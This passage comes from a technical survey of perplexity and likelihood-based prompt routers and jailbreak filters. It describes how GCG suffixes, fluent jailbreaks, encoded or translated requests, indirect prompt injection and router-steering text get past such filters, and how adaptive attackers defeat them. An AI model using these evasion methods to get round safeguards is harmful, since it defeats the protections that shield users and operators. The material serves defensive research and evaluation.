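| I | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| kill | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 20 |
| this | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| process | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| person | 0.002 | 0.1 | 50 |

Both models predict "How", "do", "I" and "this" equally well, so these words cancel in the likelihood ratio. "Kill" raises the ratio by a factor of 20 in both prompts, so only the last word separates them. The ratio for the whole prompt is 0.2 with "process" and 1,000 with "person". If 1% of prompts need a refusal, the posterior probability that the prompt needs one is 0.2% with "process" and 91% with "person". If only one prompt in 10,000 does, the posterior for "person" falls to 9%.

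The comparison does much better here than a threshold on one model. The two prompts have perplexities of 21 and 45 under the everyday model, so the earlier cut-off of 100 would let both through.

However, the example assumes that both models give the same probability to every word that doesn't matter. In practice, the refusal examples might come from informal forum posts and the everyday examples from carefully written instructions. Suppose the person with the frozen program adds 30 casually typed words, each 1.2 times as likely under the refusal model. Together they multiply the ratio by 237 (1.2³⁰), and the posterior for refusal rises from 0.2% to 32%, still assuming that 1% of prompts need one. If someone surrounds the question about killing a person with 30 polished words, each 1.2 times as likely under the everyday model, the posterior falls from 91% to 4%. No single word looks suspicious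 in either case, but small differences can accumulate, especially in longer prompts.

*IR3DE* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) reduced this kind of noise by ignoring uninformative words. Its router sends prompts to specialist language models, using a linear formula to estimate from each token's embedding which specialist the token belongs with. A word like "the" is common in every field, so its estimate is spread evenly across the specialists. The router chooses the destination by a vote among only the tokens with the most confident estimates.

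With specialists in mathematics, code, multilingual questions and following instructions, votes from the ten most confident tokens achieved 98.4% of the performance of each field's own specialist, compared with 95.0% when every token voted. But in a test on predicting text from five academic and technical fields, letting every token vote worked slightly better (100.0% against 98.2%). A likelihood router could filter tokens similarly by counting only those with ratios far from 1. This would remove the 30 casual words in the example, but it would keep a misspelling that happened to be common in the refusal examples, because that token's ratio would be far from 1 for a reason unrelated to safety.

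### Why style cancels only sometimes

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) sets out when style should cancel. Like the likelihood ratio of Ren, Liu and colleagues, it assumes that a text has a background, such as genre or formality, that is independent of its meaningful part. If the background has the same distribution in every category, the posterior reduces to

P(k | x) ∝ π_k × p(meaningful part | k)

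The background has disappeared, whereas the raw likelihood keeps it.

The table compares the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text using a fine-tuned GPT-2's perplexity and using a classifier's confidence in its own label. Low confidence marks a text as unfamiliar.

| Ordinary text | Unfamiliar text | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Subject | 0.602 | 0.789 |
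| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | Subject | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews | Length and style | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Sentences from film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Domain | 0.987 | 0.575 |

Perplexity was better at detecting changes in background in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets, and worse at detecting new subjects in both pairs that tested them. Choosing a safeguard depends more on detecting the subject than the background. A comparison router can avoid this problem only if its training examples have the same mix of styles, lengths and sources for every safeguard. Collecting crisis messages from a support forum and everyday requests from a coding assistant would break that condition. A builder could come closer to meeting it by writing matched pairs, like the two prompts about a process and a person, and fitting the models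 to those.

### Topic, intent and the person asking

Even with matched styles, likelihood most readily captures a prompt's topic. The same tendency appears in routing that models learn themselves. *RASET* (2026) reports that language models with internal experts switch experts far more when a request's topic changes than when its intent changes from safe to unsafe.

Topic is useful when it determines how a prompt should be handled, as it does for some of the virology questions that Anthropic sends to a less capable model. Intent is harder to recover. Models fitted to suitable examples could detect it when the wording reveals it, as "this person" does, but sometimes it isn't in the text. "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" might come from a parent whose toddler has opened a bottle, a nursing student, or someone thinking about suicide. Each model gives the prompt the same likelihood whoever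 sends it. If 2% of the people who ask this question are at risk, a perfect set of models would give everyone who asks it a crisis posterior of 2%.

The service can still respond sensibly, for example by giving safety information and phone numbers for a poison centre and a crisis line. To treat the three people differently, it would need more information, such as earlier messages or an answer to a follow-up question. If a router scored the whole conversation, an earlier message about feeling hopeless would affect the score, but so would the style of every other message.

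The right handling also depends on where the system is running. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six kinds:

- compliance
- refusal
- a clarifying question
- limited, safe help
- keeping to higher-priority instructions when others conflict with them
- treating instructions inside quoted text as data

The mix of responses to the same set of requests changed with the system prompt, even though a likelihood computed from the user's words alone would have stayed the same. Quoted text shows the difficulty because "Delete all the files in this folder" can be a user's own command or a line in an email that the user wants summarised.

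### Prompts that fit no group, or two

Posteriors add up to 100% even for a prompt that resembles nothing in the training data. Suppose a tax question in Swahili has log-likelihoods of −400, −410 and −415 under everyday, crisis and refusal models fitted to English. With equal priors, the everyday posterior is 99.995%, only because the everyday model predicts the text less badly than the other two. All three predict it extremely badly.

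One remedy is to add a model of general text, which serves the same purpose as the pre-trained model in the ratio with a fine-tuned one. Gururangan and colleagues had something like this unintentionally. None of their experts specialised in computer code or commercial contracts, and both kinds of text were routed mostly to the expert for web pages, which had the most varied training data of the plausible candidates. But a catch-all model can only show that a prompt doesn't fit the specialised models, so the builder still has to choose a default for such prompts, such as a check by a guard model. A very capable catch-all can also predict ordinary prompts better than the specialised model that should handle them, which causes those prompts to be misrouted.

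Other prompts need two safeguards. Someone might write that they want to die and, in the same message, ask how to break into a former partner's phone. This calls for a crisis response and a refusal to help with the phone. The posterior rule assumes that each prompt belongs to exactly one group, so a result of 50% crisis and 50% refusal could mean that the message needs both safeguards or that it needs only one and the router can't identify which.

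A builder could instead decide on each safeguard separately by comparing a model of prompts that need it with a model of prompts that don't. Two safeguards could then apply to the same prompt. With four safeguards, this takes eight models, and every prompt has to pass through all of them. Treating each combination as its own group is worse, because four safeguards have 11 combinations of two or more, and most would have few examples.

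### Routers that use other signals

A brief search of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no test of likelihood-based routing among safety behaviours. The closest published work uses classifiers, embeddings or learned risk scores instead.

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a router sends each query to an expert in law, finance or health, or rejects it. The routers could train on about 9,600 queries from each field but on none of the queries they should reject. The queries to reject came from seven collections of toxic comments, hate speech, text in Danish and Slovak, and harmless questions on other subjects. The combined score is the harmonic mean of a router's accuracy on the queries it should route and its accuracy on those it should reject, so it is low if either is low.

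| Router | Sent to the right field | Correctly rejected | Combined score | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to route | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| WideMLP, a small network that reads weighted word counts | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 4 ms |
| fastText, a simple classifier on word embeddings | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.1 ms |
| Similarity to example queries, using embeddings | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |

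WideMLP's result challenges likelihood routing, because much of the appeal of likelihood is that it needs little computation. WideMLP is a classifier that ignores word order, yet it came within four points of a language model in about a sixteenth of the time. It learned only from the three permitted fields and rejected any query that it couldn't place in one of them with 99% confidence.

However, the benchmark doesn't test the choice of a safeguard, because a racist comment and a harmless trivia question have the same correct outcome: both should be rejected. The unsafe examples are mostly abusive language, so the scores don't measure performance on inputs like a politely worded request for help with insurance fraud.

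Ganguly and colleagues built *Trust The Typical* to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. They also tested whether it could distinguish mathematics problems from prompts on unrelated subjects, but not whether it could choose a safeguard. For each of three embedding models, the system computes four measures of the prompt's position relative to a large set of safe prompts, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any of them. A simple statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, combines the twelve numbers into one score.

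The version that used a one-class support vector machine had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99 on six collections of toxic text. On XSTest, which includes harmful prompts written as counterparts to harmless ones, its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for a version that used Gaussian clusters and 0.84 for DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples. Another test involved separating better from worse responses in pairs that often differed by little more than a phrase, and every method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this partly to profanity in the supposedly safe responses. For harmful requests disguised as study questions, the AUROC was 0.98, so embeddings can capture some distinctions that go beyond wording. But a single score for how typical a prompt is would not show which safeguard an atypical prompt needs.

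*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to choosing a safeguard. A small network reads a language model's internal representation of the prompt and estimates the probability that the prompt is safe. If the probability is above 95%, the model answers normally. Otherwise the network scores four risks separately: cybercrime, economic crime, violations of privacy and violence. So a request to steal a bank customer's details and move the money can score highly on several. The system then adds learned instructions to the prompt as vectors instead of words. One set is shared by all risky prompts, and the other is a mixture of four specialised sets, weighted by the risk scores.

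Across three language models, the network correctly classified 84% to 90% of prompts as safe or risky. Identifying the particular risks was harder, with F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.80. The table shows what each part contributed with the Mistral model on three benchmarks of harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged the responses and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones out of 10.

| Added instructions | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
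|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 7.3 |
| Four specialised sets, equal weights | 65.2% | 7.1 |
| Four specialised sets, weighted by risk scores | 69.8% | 7.4 |
| Weighted specialised sets plus the shared set | 93.2% | 7.4 |

Routing by risk raised safety by less than 5 percentage points compared with equal weights, while the shared instructions raised it by more than 23. In a separate comparison, the shared instructions alone made 91.5% of responses safe but reduced their helpfulness to 5.3, because the model often gave generic refusals. Chen and colleagues suggest that the specialised sets offered weak protection because many requests did not closely match any of the four risks. The system also rescales the risk scores to make the weights add up to one, so a prompt with four low scores still gets a full-strength mixture, much like the Swahili question above.

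HiRoute chooses among kinds of guidance for harmful requests, and none of its four categories covers a person in crisis. But its results suggest a safer way to use uncertain posteriors. A likelihood router could apply a general safeguard to every prompt that might need one, and use the posteriors only to decide what else the reply should contain. A wrong category would then make the reply less helpful but leave the basic protection in place.

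## Screening for adversarial prompts with perplexity

One widely built kind of likelihood router is a perplexity filter that flags prompts containing machine-optimised strings. Such strings became a practical concern in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It takes a harmful request that a chatbot would refuse and adds a suffix, which may start as 20 exclamation marks. An algorithm then repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix, using the internals of an open model to find changes that make the model more likely to comply. The finished suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. It can also work on other models, including commercial chatbots whose internals the attacker cannot access.

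This process does not reward readable text, so language models assign the suffixes very low probability. A threshold router is well suited to detecting them as long as attackers ignore the filter when they write their prompts, as they did in nearly all the tests below.

### A threshold near 1,000

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran GCG on the open chat model Vicuna, using 67 harmful requests, and measured the perplexity of the resulting prompts with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the working attacks were above 200. The only low scores came from prompts that still ended in the exclamation marks GCG starts with, and these did not work as attacks. For comparison, they also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 79 handwritten jailbreaks. The jailbreaks had low perplexities, like ordinary text.

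Alon and Kamfonas chose a perplexity threshold of 997 because it maximised the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to catching attacks. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. The one-letter typo that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested would also push a harmless sentence over this threshold. GPT-2 gave no valid score for some one-word messages, such as "yes", "no" and "continue", because it had no earlier token to predict them from, so a router needs a separate rule for these.

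Length helps to separate GCG prompts from ordinary prompts with huge perplexities. A GCG prompt is fairly long because the suffix follows a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens, using LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
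|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

On test prompts, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. The F2 scores imply that it wrongly flagged one of the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. If the threshold of 1,000 also missed every handwritten jailbreak, it caught 91% to 94% of the GCG attacks and wrongly flagged about 20 to 80 ordinary prompts.

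Unlike a simple threshold, the classifier needs examples of attacks for training. All the GCG examples used to train and test it came from one algorithm with its default settings, so it might do worse on strings from a different optimiser.

### Scoring the worst stretch

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. If a 400-token article with a perplexity of 20 is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 26. Windowed perplexity, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced as a filter against GCG, solves this by scoring short stretches and keeping the highest score. With a 20-token window that moves one token at a time, the example scores 5,000. If the filter instead used separate 20-token blocks and the suffix were split evenly between two of them, neither would score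 above about 316.

The same method also makes harmless but unusual text stand out. The random video identifier from the earlier example would raise the perplexity of a 400-token prompt only from 20 to 21, but a 20-token window containing it would have a perplexity of 59, and a 10-token window 177. A builder therefore has to set the threshold using windowed scores of ordinary prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, warn that an isolated spike is not enough to identify an attack. Their detector looks for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty across many tokens, which a single odd word would not cause.

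### Two heuristics in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA offers two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safeguards to applications that use language models. The table gives the default thresholds and test results from NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*. Both checks compute perplexity with gpt2-large, the second-largest version of GPT-2.

| Heuristic | Default threshold | What it flags | Attacks caught | False alarms |
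|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix perplexity | 1,845.65 | Unpredictable text at the start or end | 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts | 0.04% |
| Length divided by perplexity | 89.79 | Long, predictable text | 31.19% of a mixed set of jailbreaks | 7.44% |

The prefix and suffix check resembles windowed perplexity, but it examines only the two ends of the prompt, so it could miss an adversarial string in the middle. It applies only to prompts of more than 20 words, which excludes the short messages that caused problems for a simple threshold. It detected 49 of 50 prompts because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same prompts. New attacks could score lower and escape detection.

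The other heuristic flags prompts whose perplexity is low for their length. A prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 150, so NeMo flags it. Gibberish of the same length with a perplexity of 2,000 scores 1.5 and passes. This rule can catch handwritten jailbreaks, which often describe a long fictional scenario in fluent English. In NVIDIA's data, the median score was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts.

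But much harmless text is also long and fluent. When NVIDIA inspected the false alarms, it found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. If the false-alarm rates NVIDIA measured held for a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day, the length heuristic would wrongly flag 74,400 of them, and the prefix and suffix check would wrongly flag 400.

NVIDIA intends both heuristics only for English and expects significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. The heuristics also add more delay than a filter that reuses the answering model's own probabilities. When NVIDIA ran them as a separate service, a check took 115 milliseconds on average with a GPU and about two seconds without one. If that service fails, NeMo lets the prompt through and returns no error to the application, so an operator who doesn't monitor the detector could lose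 this protection without noticing.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will retrieve, such as an email. The instructions might tell the agent to forward the user's private data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter and other defences against such attacks. The filter scored only the retrieved text, which is the part an attacker controls.

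One of the attacks, Beam Search, produces strings of unrelated tokens much like GCG's. The filter did well against these, detecting 75% of those made for Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any benign emails. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it detected 68% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the window sizes tested, 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% with no false alarms, or 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

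The filter did poorly against Actor Critic and TAP, two attacks that use a language model to write and refine readable instructions. Shi and colleagues later developed attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then added a perplexity filter that flagged 1% of benign examples, which they already consider a high rate of false alarms. The best attack still made the model leak a user's passport number more than 90% of the time.

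They also expect code, web addresses and mathematics to trigger false alarms, and doubt that one threshold and window size would suit every topic. They did not test either concern, and the benign sample for their detection rates consisted of emails.

The strongest defence in these tests was a classifier that received the user's request and the model's proposed action, but not the retrieved text, and judged whether the action made sense. For example, sending a new email is suspicious if the user asked for a summary of an existing one. A likelihood score computed from the retrieved text cannot detect that mismatch.

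### No detections in 3,000 records

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), audited six jailbreak defences, including a perplexity filter, using only fluent attacks. They collected 100 prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. One long prompt, which contains no strange strings, asks the model to play a group of plane-crash survivors, including a pharmacologist and a weapons manufacturer, who have to answer questions from a remote village.

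The researchers ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. Their perplexity detector used a sliding window of ten tokens and five thresholds. Testing 100 prompts with each model and threshold gave 3,000 records, and the detector flagged none of them. In 346, the model had complied with the harmful request. Before looking at the results, the researchers had predicted that the detector would find almost nothing at any threshold.

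The attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without any defence and 11.5% of the time with the filter. The filter cannot have caused this difference, because it never intervened. The choice of model mattered much more. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, while Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the 346 successful jailbreaks in the filter test.

Pratap and colleagues call the detection boundary "inverted", meaning that the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below those of ordinary prompts. If so, lowering the threshold would not help, because it would flag most ordinary traffic before it caught the attacks. However, they give no perplexity figures for ordinary prompts, so their zero detections show only that the jailbreaks stayed below the five thresholds. The NeMo length heuristic is better evidence of an inversion, since it can catch some jailbreaks because they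 are long and predictable.

The audit's 3,000 records also cover only 100 prompts, each repeated 30 times. If we treat those prompts as a random sample of public jailbreaks, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The detector also differed from the GPT-2 filter that Alon and Kamfonas used, and the researchers did not test it on any machine-optimised strings. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether it would have caught the attacks that perplexity filters are meant to catch.

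### Guard models on the same prompts

Three studies compared perplexity filters with guard models on the same kinds of attack. *From static to adaptive* (2025) tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service on six attacks, with 850 prompts per attack. The researchers repeated the test with prompts made for five target models. The table shows the range of detection rates across those models.

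| Attack | Perplexity | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 33–79% | 32–78% | 7–13% |
| Base64 (request encoded as letters and digits) | 95% | 34–50% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (readable text from an automated search) | 0–23% | 38–77% | 4–9% |
| PAIR (text written by another language model) | 0–10% | 53–75% | 3–7% |
| DrAttack (request split into harmless-looking parts) | 0–97% | 55–85% | 3–4% |
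| Zulu (translated request) | 0% | 35–58% | 0% |

Perplexity was clearly better than Llama Guard only on Base64. The range for DrAttack is misleading because the filter caught 97% of the prompts made for one model and none made for the other four. The zero for Zulu is surprising because Feng and colleagues' perplexity monitor wrongly flagged many harmless Swahili conversations. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into many short pieces, and some of these are easy to predict, which keeps the perplexity per token below a threshold meant for gibberish.

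Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Llama 3 8B in their survey of jailbreak guardrails. The table shows the share of attack prompts each guardrail caught before the model answered.

| Guardrail | GCG | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 38% | 4% |
| Llama Guard | 61% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 65% |
| GuardReasoner | 100% | 72% |

The perplexity filter was the weakest of the four, even against optimised suffixes. It caught nothing from the other eight attacks. Three of those adapt their prompts to the target system, but the other five got past the filter without adapting. Attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time with the filter and 23.7% of the time with no guardrail.

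The filter had the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful, and it added almost no delay. GuardReasoner, which generates written reasoning before classifying a prompt, was among the slowest. The filter's low detection rate for GCG may be partly due to its threshold. Wang and colleagues set this at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a benchmark, so a single oddly worded request can make it very high.

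In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a much lower perplexity threshold of 106, chosen by a method meant to keep false alarms to around 1%. They applied ten jailbreak techniques, none of them optimised suffixes, to 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 jailbreaks. The perplexity filter stopped 28.7% of these, compared with 57.5% for Llama Guard and 39.2% for OpenAI's moderation service.

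The lower threshold seems to have caused many false alarms. Yang and colleagues combine each guardrail's detection and false-alarm rates into a single score, and the perplexity filter's score implies that it flagged about a quarter of their 2,000 safe prompts. These prompts were instructions from the Alpaca dataset, many of which are short, so the effect of length on perplexity may explain many of the false alarms.

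### Handling a flagged prompt

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will flag mostly ordinary prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an optimised string, and a filter achieves the rates that NVIDIA reports for its prefix and suffix check. Out of a million prompts, it would flag about ten attacks and 400 ordinary prompts. If the service refused every flagged prompt, nearly all of those refusals would be mistakes.

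A flag shows that part of a prompt is unusual, but choosing a safeguard also requires knowing what the text means. Someone might use Base64 to disguise a request for malware, while a programmer might paste in a Base64 string to find out why an image won't load. Both strings have similarly high perplexity.

Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard undoes three kinds of disguise before passing a prompt to Llama Guard. It decodes Base64, reverses Caesar ciphers (which shift each letter by a fixed number of places) and translates Zulu into English. These steps alone raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 57.7% to 76.2% and added only about 38 milliseconds. When Llama Guard was also trained on examples of jailbreaks, the share rose to 94.1%. A system could handle optimised suffixes by using windowed perplexity to find and remove them, then having a guard model judge the remaining request.

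The absence of a flag reveals no more than a flag does about which safeguard a prompt needs. Wang and colleagues' threshold was high enough to let through every plain harmful request in the benchmark they used to set it. A perplexity filter would also pass a fluent message from someone in crisis, but it could block a short, misspelled plea for help. A router can avoid both errors by using the flag only to trigger extra checks, while running its guard model and crisis detection on every prompt.

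## Prompts written with the router in mind

Unlike most of the attackers in those tests, someone who knows or can guess which score a router uses can choose words to raise or lower it.

### Three aims

The most familiar aim is to make a harmful request look ordinary so that the router applies no safeguard. With a threshold router, this means keeping the prompt's score below the cut-off.

An attacker may also want a prompt to get a weaker safeguard than it normally would. In a comparison router, added text can shift the likelihood ratio towards another destination, as the 30 polished words did in the earlier example. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker can gain by adding text when a router chooses between a strong and a weak language model. On 250 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, the strong model (GPT-4o) gave harmful answers 10.4% of the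 time and the weak one (Mixtral-8x7B) 76%. Against the most vulnerable of four routers, added text diverted 92% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, and the share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 73%. For the other three routers, the share rose by at most 14 percentage points.

The third aim is to make ordinary users' prompts trigger false alarms. The attacker has to get text into prompts that other people send, for example by tampering with a shared prompt template. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker with access to the parameters of the guard model Llama Guard 3 could make it block more than 97% of safe requests by adding about 30 characters. Without such access, the attacks made GPT-4o refuse fewer than 16% of safe requests. A perplexity filter would be an easier target, because any sufficiently unpredictable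 text raises its score. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses harmless-looking images, and warns that users frustrated by repeated false alarms may switch the safety system off.

Lowering a perplexity threshold makes it harder for prompt writers to pass a prompt off as ordinary but easier for them to force false alarms.

### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold restricts only one number, which a vast range of texts can share. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to 20 equally likely choices per token. There are then about 20⁵⁰, or 10⁶⁵, typical 50-token texts with a perplexity near 20. The filter has to let nearly all of them through, because ordinary users send text like this. These texts include many wordings of almost any request, including harmful ones.

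Fluent jailbreaks pass a likelihood-based filter because their text is predictable, even when their writers know nothing about the filter. The filter's usefulness against an attacker who knows about it depends on whether an optimiser can find strings that are both predictable and effective as jailbreaks.

### The first tests against informed attackers

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their plain filter scored the whole prompt, and their windowed filter scored stretches of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that a harmful request without a suffix would pass. When the attacks used ordinary GCG suffixes, at most 1% of those on any of five models got past the plain filter, and none got past the windowed one.

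The team then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the optimiser's objective. Nearly all the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. When the team increased the penalty further, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. The windowed filter's success also depended on how long its window was relative to the suffix, whose length the attacker chooses.

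Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many users' prompts untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

They were more optimistic about robustness. Detectors of manipulated images had failed against attackers who knew about them, but the text optimiser could not find prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. Searching over discrete tokens also takes a lot of compute, and their attacks used 513,000 model evaluations. But they had tested only the optimisers available in 2023. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted stronger attacks to 12 defences of several kinds and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although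 most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A filter that informed attackers can pass may still be worth having if passing it takes more work or makes attacks less effective. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured both effects. They used a much simpler language model, which predicts each token from the one before it:

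P(w | v) = count of v followed by w / count of v

The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. Scoring a prompt requires only a table lookup. The filter computes perplexity in a moving window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of real text stays below.

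The filter stopped almost all unadapted GCG and PRS attacks, the two kinds that optimise strings of tokens. PRS adds a fixed template and searches for a suffix by random substitution. The team then adapted five attacks to consider only text that passes the filter. The table gives average success rates over ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
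| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (builds a suffix from likely next tokens) | 10% | 10% |

PRS remained far more successful than the attacks designed to produce fluent text. A builder who tests a filter only against those fluent attacks would therefore underestimate what an informed attacker can do.

The benefit was larger for some models. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful requests, the filter cut PRS's success rate from 90% to 62%. Boreiko and colleagues also compared the filter with a windowed one that uses Llama 2's own perplexity.

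| Filter | Attack success | Median computation per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Llama 2's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations |

Filtering prompts by the language model's own perplexity made the attack require about seven times as much computation as with no filter, but no less successful. Boreiko and colleagues call this "security by obscurity", because the added computation makes weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

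The attacks also need little compute in absolute terms. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single modern data-centre GPU can exceed, the three attacks would take about 6, 9 and 39 minutes. Those times might discourage someone who needs thousands of different attacks, but not someone who wants one dangerous answer. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a defence that takes a cluster of GPUs a day to defeat should not count as truly secure.

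A stricter threshold gives more protection. When the filter let through only 95% of real text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But a service would then reject about one ordinary text in 20, and far more in some languages. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 69% of a set of requests translated into Finnish, 52% in Czech and 38% in French, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. A perplexity filter is therefore a reasonable way to remove careless attacks, but it hinders an informed attacker too little for a router to rely on it.

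### Following the score through the prompt

Averaging discards the order in which unpredictable tokens occur. The detector Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented at ICML 2026 uses that order to look for the point where an optimised suffix begins. It applies CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection.

At each token, the detector measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. It also needs a baseline, which it gets from the operator's fixed system prompt. Let m be the median entropy there and s a robust measure of spread (1.4826 times the median distance from m, which is comparable to a standard deviation). For each user token t with entropy H_t, the detector computes

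Z_t = (H_t − m) / s

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k)

The running total W starts at zero. It grows while entropy stays above the baseline and shrinks towards zero when entropy falls below it. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k can make the detector less sensitive, but it was zero in the main tests.

In this invented example, m is 2, s is 1 and h is 4. A suffix begins at the fifth token.

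| Token | Entropy | Z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The alarm sounds at token 8. The total was last zero at token 3, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at token 4, one token too early. A single token with an entropy of 5 would raise the total by only 3, and later tokens with low entropy would lower it again.

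To test the detector, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five families of attack, several of which are designed to produce fluent text. They paired these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half multilingual questions and half instructions, chosen to match the fluent attacks in perplexity. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore could do no better than guessing. The table gives AUROCs. The results for windowed perplexity use the window size with the highest F1 score for each model.

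| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The improvement came mainly from accumulating evidence along the prompt, not from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, the same running total reached an AUROC of 0.92 when applied to each token's negative log-probability. Token likelihoods can therefore reveal an attack even when their average does not. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still kept entropy because it let them use the system prompt as a baseline.

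The detector also located the attacks well. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged triggered it inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless prompts. With windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts triggered the detector purely inside the suffix, depending on window size.

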